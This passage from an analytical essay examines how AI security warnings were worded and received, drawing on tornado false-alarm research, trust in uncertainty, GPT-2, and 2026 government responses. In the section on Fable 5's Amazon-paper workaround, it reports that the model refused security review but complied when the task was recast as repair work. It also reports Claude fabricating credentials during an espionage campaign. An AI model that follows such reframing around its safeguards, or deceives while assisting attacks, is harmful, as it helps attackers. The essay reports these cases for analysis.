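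Of those who did read about an incident, 73 percent went on to other pages about it or about security in general. They were more likely to do so when the stolen data was more sensitive and when the first page they read about the incident had a positive tone. The link with tone is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that a calmer article would make more people act, but it doesn't support the idea that readers need to be frightened into acting.

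*(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (2020) reports on 63 people who had an account on a breached site. Researchers could see whether they changed their password for that site, and 21 did, 15 of them within three months. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 46 percent. Of the 21, 14 also changed at least one similar password elsewhere within a month.

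In an earlier survey that Bhagavatula and colleagues cite, less than a third of the people who saw a notice that their password was compromised said they intended to change it. About the same share actually changed theirs in the other study. The two groups differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that many people decide from the start not to change their password, rather than meaning to and forgetting.

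All of this work predates today's AI assistants, and few studies have directly measured what people do after an AI security warning. The older figures suggest that most Gmail users did nothing after either story. If so, an exaggerated warning would waste less time than the 2.5 billion figure implies, but an accurate one would also protect fewer people than intended.

### Tornado warnings and the boy who cried wolf

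Many people believe that false alarms destroy trust, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because forecasters record every warning and every tornado. Their usual measure is the false-alarm ratio:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + correct warnings).

Nationally it is about 75 percent, so no tornado appears in the warned area after three out of four warnings.

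In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), economists Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. The analysis adjusted for other factors, but it couldn't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

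For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people, usually within a few weeks of a tornado or warning in their area, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The odds of acting fell by 2 percent for each additional percentage point in the ratio, so a ratio 10 points higher would reduce the odds by 18 percent. If 70 percent of people would otherwise act, about 66 percent would still do so. The same 10-point difference would reduce the odds of taking shelter by 39 percent.

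Yet people didn't seem to know how many false alarms they had experienced. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65 percent rated false alarms in their area as 1 or 2, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50 percent in most places. In the full statistical model, the actual ratio didn't predict people's ratings, and their ratings didn't predict their behavior. If false alarms made people less careful, they did so without making people think false alarms were common.

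People mean different things by a false alarm, which may be part of the explanation. About 41 percent of the respondents described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35 percent described a warning without good cause, and some of them mentioned mistakes or lies. A few said there was no such thing as a false alarm. Many people apparently forgive a forecaster for warning of an event that could have happened, and don't count the warning as a false alarm. The low response rate (11 percent) is another reason for caution, because people who distrust official warnings may also hang up on researchers.

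A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States online in 2016 and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in their county didn't predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were frequent were, if anything, more likely to have acted. But the average ratio in the respondents' counties was almost 90 percent, and for about 30 percent of respondents it was 100 percent. Because so few respondents lived where warnings were usually right, the survey was poorly suited to showing whether more reliable warnings would change behavior.

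*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a controlled experiment on false alarms. Participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer program advised them, and its rate of false alarms differed between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

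Accounts of this experiment differ as much as some accounts of AI findings do. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as reporting "a significant cry wolf effect" of moderate size. Lim and colleagues cite the same paper among research that "strongly suggests no false alarm effect." Both descriptions have some basis, since a large change in the false-alarm rate had an effect and a small one didn't, but Lim and colleagues leave out the main result.

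These studies suggest that frequent false alarms make some people less careful, while most respond much as before. But warning less often also has risks. In recent years forecasters have used "a higher threshold for warning," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and they miss more tornadoes as a result. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and shorter notice affect casualties about equally, so forecasters can't save lives just by trading one for the other.

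### Stating uncertainty without losing trust

The improvement LeClerc and Joslyn found came from telling people more about the uncertainty, although researchers and officials often fear that people will take an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one of them, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower."

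Across the four experiments, adding a range reduced trust in the number slightly, by about 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number barely changed with a range and fell slightly with the vague sentence. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make people see the number as uncertain either. In the experiment about migration, a divisive subject in Britain, people's attitudes affected how much they trusted the number but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

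The researchers repeated the test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some versions of a real article gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 percent, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%." Readers of that version saw the figure as less certain but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range again slightly reduced trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

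These were official statistics about the present. A warning about AI is usually about what attackers could do and often comes from a company with something to sell, so readers may be less forgiving. Still, the results give no reason to leave out the numbers. The agency in the invented Quillby example could have given the attack's success rate and its likely range instead of writing "may," and on this evidence it would probably have lost little trust.

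### Justified warnings that come to nothing

A warning can be right even if no harm follows. Suppose that a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, and that the harm will occur with probability p unless people take the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile on average if

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If installing an update takes 10 minutes and recovering from a stolen account takes 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, the update is worth installing when the chance of theft is above 10/2,400, or about 0.4 percent. If experts issued a warning every time the chance was exactly that high, no theft would follow 239 out of 240 warnings, but all 240 would still have been good advice.

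This calculation treats each warning as if there would never be another. If a false alarm also makes people less likely to respond next time, the warner should count that as a further cost, K. Failing to warn of a real attack can also damage trust, at a cost of M. Warning is then the better choice if

C + (1 − p) × K < p × (L + M), or p > (C + K) / (L + M + K).

Suppose protecting against an attack costs 1 and an attack without protection causes a loss of 100. Ignoring trust, a warning is worthwhile once the probability of an attack exceeds 1 percent. If a false alarm also loses trust worth 4, that threshold rises to 4.8 percent. If a missed attack loses trust worth 20 as well, it falls to 4.0 percent. These values are invented, but the tornado studies suggest that false alarms seldom damage trust so much that warners should wait until they are nearly certain.

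Whether a warning is justified therefore depends on the evidence available when someone issues it. Figueroa's post was justified because the attack worked and the precaution took almost no effort. The absence of known attacks doesn't count against the post, and Google's new defenses may be part of the reason there were none. The advice to change 2.5 billion passwords was not justified, and would not have been even if criminals had broken into Gmail the following week for an unrelated reason.

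### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

GPT-2 is probably the best-remembered false alarm in AI. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing concerns that people would use it to produce spam and false news. Many headlines called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI published increasingly large versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

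The harm people feared from GPT-2 did not occur, but the warning may not have been a mistake. Researchers lost a few months of access to a model that soon looked primitive, and OpenAI had called the staged release an experiment. The phrase "too dangerous to release" made a precaution taken under uncertainty sound like a confident prediction, which is what people remember.

Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview in 2026, and critics who called the model's reputation a sales pitch were in effect accusing the company of crying wolf. One false alarm is weak evidence of carelessness if careful companies' warnings also usually fail to come true. Suppose careful companies' warnings come true 20 percent of the time and careless companies' warnings 5 percent of the time, and a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be either. If one of its warnings comes to nothing, the odds that it is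 careful are multiplied by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and the probability drops from 50 to 46 percent. After five false alarms in a row, the probability would be about 30 percent. If the first warning had come true instead, it would have risen to 80 percent.

One false alarm from 2019 is thus weak evidence about OpenAI, and weaker evidence about Anthropic, which didn't issue it. OpenAI's warning was also based on concern about how people might use fluent text, whereas Anthropic had counted working exploits and could point to flaws that vendors then patched.

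The tornado research applies only loosely to such cases. One public agency issues tornado warnings, and people can usually see within an hour whether a warning was right. AI warnings come from many companies, and their outcomes may take years to emerge or never become public. As Rader and Wash note, people often can't see the consequences of their security decisions. Careless warners could therefore escape blame for false alarms, while careful ones could get no credit for the attacks they helped prevent. Nobody seems to have measured how false alarms about AI affect later behavior, so claims that the public has stopped listening are guesses.

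Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check than warnings. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that most forecasters had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, which may have inclined him toward this conclusion, but his own forecasts were also too low. He had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

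The assumption that AI companies always exaggerate what their models will soon do was therefore a poor reason to dismiss warnings. But Todd scored forecasts of progress and revenue, so the result doesn't show that warnings of harm were accurate. A model can improve faster than expected without anyone using it to cause the predicted harm.

Wrongly dismissing a threat can also reduce credibility. According to Lim and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a study of tornado warnings, found that missed tornadoes as well as false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond to future warnings. The second result is based on what people said they would do. The agency had also failed to warn people, rather than telling them they were safe, and an explicit reassurance that proves wrong might well do more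 damage.

It may also do so less visibly. A false alarm leaves a headline that people can mock years later, but someone who skips a precaution because an expert dismissed the danger may never connect the resulting loss with the dismissal. Specific wording protects experts from both false alarms and false reassurance. An expert who had called the encryption rumors unproven, rather than refuted, had nothing to take back when the laboratories confirmed weaknesses on December 5, 2026.

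## What governments did in response

A government can respond to an AI security finding by holding a hearing, issuing advice, testing the product or banning it. If officials act on a distorted account of the finding, their actions affect people who never read that account. But officials may also know more than the public, so a response that looks out of proportion to the published finding could be in proportion to secret information.

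| Case | Finding | Officials' wording | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, November 2025 | Claude did much of the hands-on work in attacks on about 30 organizations | "largely executed without human intervention at scale" | House hearing |
| Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | The model exploited many software flaws and took over a weakly defended test network | "The timeline is not years, it is months" | Voluntary testing of new models; advice to company boards |
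| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon researchers got past a safeguard, with results that weaker models could match | A "jailbreak" that opened the full hacking ability of a more advanced model | Ban on access by foreign nationals, withdrawn after 18 days |
| Encryption, December 2026 | AI companies found undisclosed weaknesses in some encryption now in use | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Request to pause research; possible security clearances |

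### The House letter on the espionage report

Thirteen days after Anthropic published its report on the spying campaign, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) invited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The committee's letter is more careful than much of the news coverage. It applies the 80 to 90 percent figure only to the "tactical workload" and notes that people made the strategic decisions and that Claude overstated its progress and fabricated credentials.

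Anthropic's report was ambiguous about what directed the attack, but the committee chose the stronger reading and described Claude Code as "both the orchestrator and execution engine."

The House Homeland Security Committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), was milder. Its headline calls the campaign "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous," which fits the evidence better than Anthropic's "AI-orchestrated." Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) used Anthropic's stronger term and stated as fact that this was the first documented case.

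Nothing in the letter suggests that the committee knew more than the public. Its footnotes cite Anthropic's report and an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. The committee could have learned more at the December 17 hearing, but the witness list in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) has four people from private companies and nobody from an agency that might have seen the evidence. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, instead of Amodei. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* quotes Representative Andy Ogles as saying, "If we don't get this right, we're screwed," and reports that Anthropic's findings were the focus of the hearing.

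Despite such language, a hearing was a proportionate response to a report that outsiders couldn't check. The hearing restricted nobody, so there was nothing to reverse when doubts about the report remained.

### Mythos Preview and the "months" statement

Even within the US government, some agencies knew more about Mythos Preview than others in April 2026. The NSA was using the model, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was reportedly testing it. CISA, the agency that helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks, had been briefed but had no access, according to Axios. Government Executive (2026) reported that by May, General Rudd of the NSA had also briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

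Other politicians relied on what Anthropic had published. In a letter urging the Department of Homeland Security to act, Senate Democrats repeated the claim about thousands of severe flaws but kept the words "According to the company." They also cited researchers' estimates that such models would be broadly available within six to twelve months.

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Nine days later, Senator Warner told the banking committee about the test on classified systems while arguing for mandatory testing before release, as The Next Web points out. The posts that spread his quotation left out that argument.

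On June 22, the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance between the United States and four other English-speaking countries, published a joint warning. They predicted that the most advanced models would exceed industry expectations and transform "both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" within months rather than years. The headline of NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) mentioned attacks but not defense. The agencies named no company, but the story linked their statement to Anthropic's models.

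Some of these agencies probably had better evidence than the public, since US officials had seen Mythos tested on classified networks. The forecast has also held up fairly well. By December, AI models had taken over a hardened but unmonitored test network, and Britain had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. But "months" has no upper limit, so it is hard to say what would have proved the agencies wrong. They advised company boards to make sure their security controls would work during a real incident, which was worth doing even if the forecast was years too early.

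### The Fable 5 directive

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, which was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to keep both models from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

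The order followed a warning from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the United States had never before used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in wide public use.

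The official letter contained almost no explanation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country and identified no military use. The essay also questions whether letting someone use a model online counts as an export.

Officials gave their reasons for the export controls to reporters and on social media. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened "the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been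 jailbroken* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

### What the Amazon paper showed

Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties, gave a much less alarming account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had given several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as routine repair work. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris saw this as ordinary defensive work and argued that no one could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

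Moussouris was apparently the only outside expert to have read the paper. Anthropic chose her to read it, and she has spent years opposing broad export controls on security tools. But she also advises the Commerce Department, and her main point doesn't depend on her opinions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. If a weaker model produces the same output, that output can't show that the workaround unlocked Fable 5's full hacking ability.

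Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On June 12, Anthropic described a bypass that had identified a few minor, previously known flaws. On June 30, it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so the omission doesn't make the officials' claim correct. But it may explain part of the disagreement. A script that tests a repair often has to try to trigger the flaw, so one person can call it a test and another an exploit.

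More than 100 security experts and leaders asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, KIRO 7 reported. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. According to Moussouris, colleagues who signed had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter reflects their opinion of the ban, not an assessment of Amazon's findings.

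The government's best argument was that someone might later find a bypass that worked broadly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so such a bypass would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found one. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on June 9, after a few days of testing, a team leader at Britain's AI Security Institute had announced "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. This was a more serious sign of weakness than Amazon's result as Moussouris describes it, but it isn't clear whether it influenced the order.

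Officials may also have had unpublished information. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, but couldn't establish what evidence there was, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the subject. Politico's reporting, as summarized by IAPP, points to the simpler explanation that officials felt Amazon's findings were "proof" enough. If so, their action fit the retelling of those findings better than the findings themselves.

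Officials who rightly feared a wider bypass still had narrower options, such as first testing Amazon's technique on other models. Instead, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, according to a source familiar with the company.

### How the directive ended

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. It was unclear what had changed officials' minds, according to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

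By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company admitted that the classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests, which then went to an older model. Because attackers are rare, a classifier can block many more harmless requests than malicious ones. If users send 10 million programming requests, 1,000 of them from attackers, a classifier that blocks 99 percent of the attackers' requests and 2 percent of everyone else's will stop 990 malicious requests and about 200,000 harmless ones.

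Officials and companies also had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

On this scale, Amazon's technique would score low on the first item, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on the last, because asking a model to repair software is not an obscure idea. The companies drafting the scale have an interest in low scores, but even with a biased scale, someone would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models before calling the bypass serious.

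### The NSA and AI research on encryption

The encryption case differs from the other three because officials knew far more than the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China could steal the work.

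On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering broader limits. In the version The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two unnamed sources described possible security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users could do, and giving the agency a "first look" at important findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

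Some accounts made the existing pause sound more forceful. Soghoian wrote that the NSA had "already shut down" the companies' research, but sources told Reuters that the three companies had paused it at the agency's request. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had complied. Still, a company that saw the government take Fable 5 offline in June may not feel free to refuse a request from the NSA.

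Distorted news coverage can't have caused the pause. Anthropic had been holding back since October, according to one of Reuters' sources, and the public rumors began in the second half of November. The coverage could have influenced the timing of the public warning on December 2, which came sooner than the companies expected, but VandeHei attributes the hurry to what officials had learned privately.

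Outsiders cannot judge whether the proposed limits fit the secret findings. The argument for the limits is that replacing encryption takes years, and a rival could steal any new attack method in the meantime. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work.

Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, replies that consumers, businesses and the government could be more exposed if researchers can't look for weaknesses. The headline of Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, includes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The attack on HAWK supports Castro's point, because an AI model found the weakness while there was still time to keep the scheme out of real products. The replacements for today's encryption need the same kind of testing, and strict limits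 could slow that testing just as organizations adopt the replacements. A rule that only gave the NSA a first look would hinder this testing less than one that required clearances.

As of December 7 the limits were still proposals, so the government had nothing to revise. According to Reuters, requiring clearances would be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

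### The case that alarm diverted attention

The Treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director took part in urgent calls about the Amazon report. Moussouris argues that the government worried about the wrong thing in June. "The models' capabilities are not what make them dangerous. The bugs are," she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. During the ban, defenders lost access to a tool for finding flaws, while attackers could still use other models. Moussouris also points to earlier controls that backfired. In the 1990s, export rules led companies to ship browsers with weak encryption, and a 2013 international agreement covered "intrusion software" so broadly that it threatened to delay sharing information about flaws.

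The most useful precautions seldom make the news. After the story about classified systems, advisers quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) recommended dividing networks into separate parts, isolating vulnerable systems and improving intruder detection. These measures also help against human attackers.

The four cases don show whether officials would have spent the time on ordinary software flaws if the alarm had been smaller, because none provides records of staff hours, budgets or delayed repairs. But the June 2 executive order, which came eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, included an interagency clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. This suggests that concern about a powerful model helped, or at least didn't prevent, work on ordinary flaws.

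### The case that alarm brought overdue action

The move to post-quantum encryption is the best example of action that was needed anyway. Suppose an agency needs 5 years to replace its encryption, and its files must stay secret for another 10. Enemies may already be collecting the encrypted files to decrypt later, so the agency should start 15 years before anyone can break the old method. If the first practical attack came in 2038, the agency would have had to start in 2023. In that case, an exaggerated warning that led it to start in 2026 would still have done some good.

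But the dramatic coverage of late 2026 deserves only part of the credit. An executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal deadline for the transition from 2035 to 2030, Otto reported, and Google had set itself a target of 2029. The requirement that new national security systems use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027, also predates the December warnings. Reuters does credit the December 2 announcement with prompting Google and Mozilla to move even faster, but that announcement was an official statement about real findings, so the speed-up is weak evidence that exaggeration helps.

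In all four cases, government attention followed a report or a story, but that sequence doesn't show that officials would have acted differently if the account had been more accurate. They were also briefed privately, so much of what they knew isn't public. The Fable 5 order comes closest to an action based on a distortion, because officials described the finding in terms that the later tests contradicted, but they may have had a reason they kept secret.

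Richard Horne, who leads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called on organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. But for most users and systems, he recommended improving general security and taking "a measured approach" to the change.
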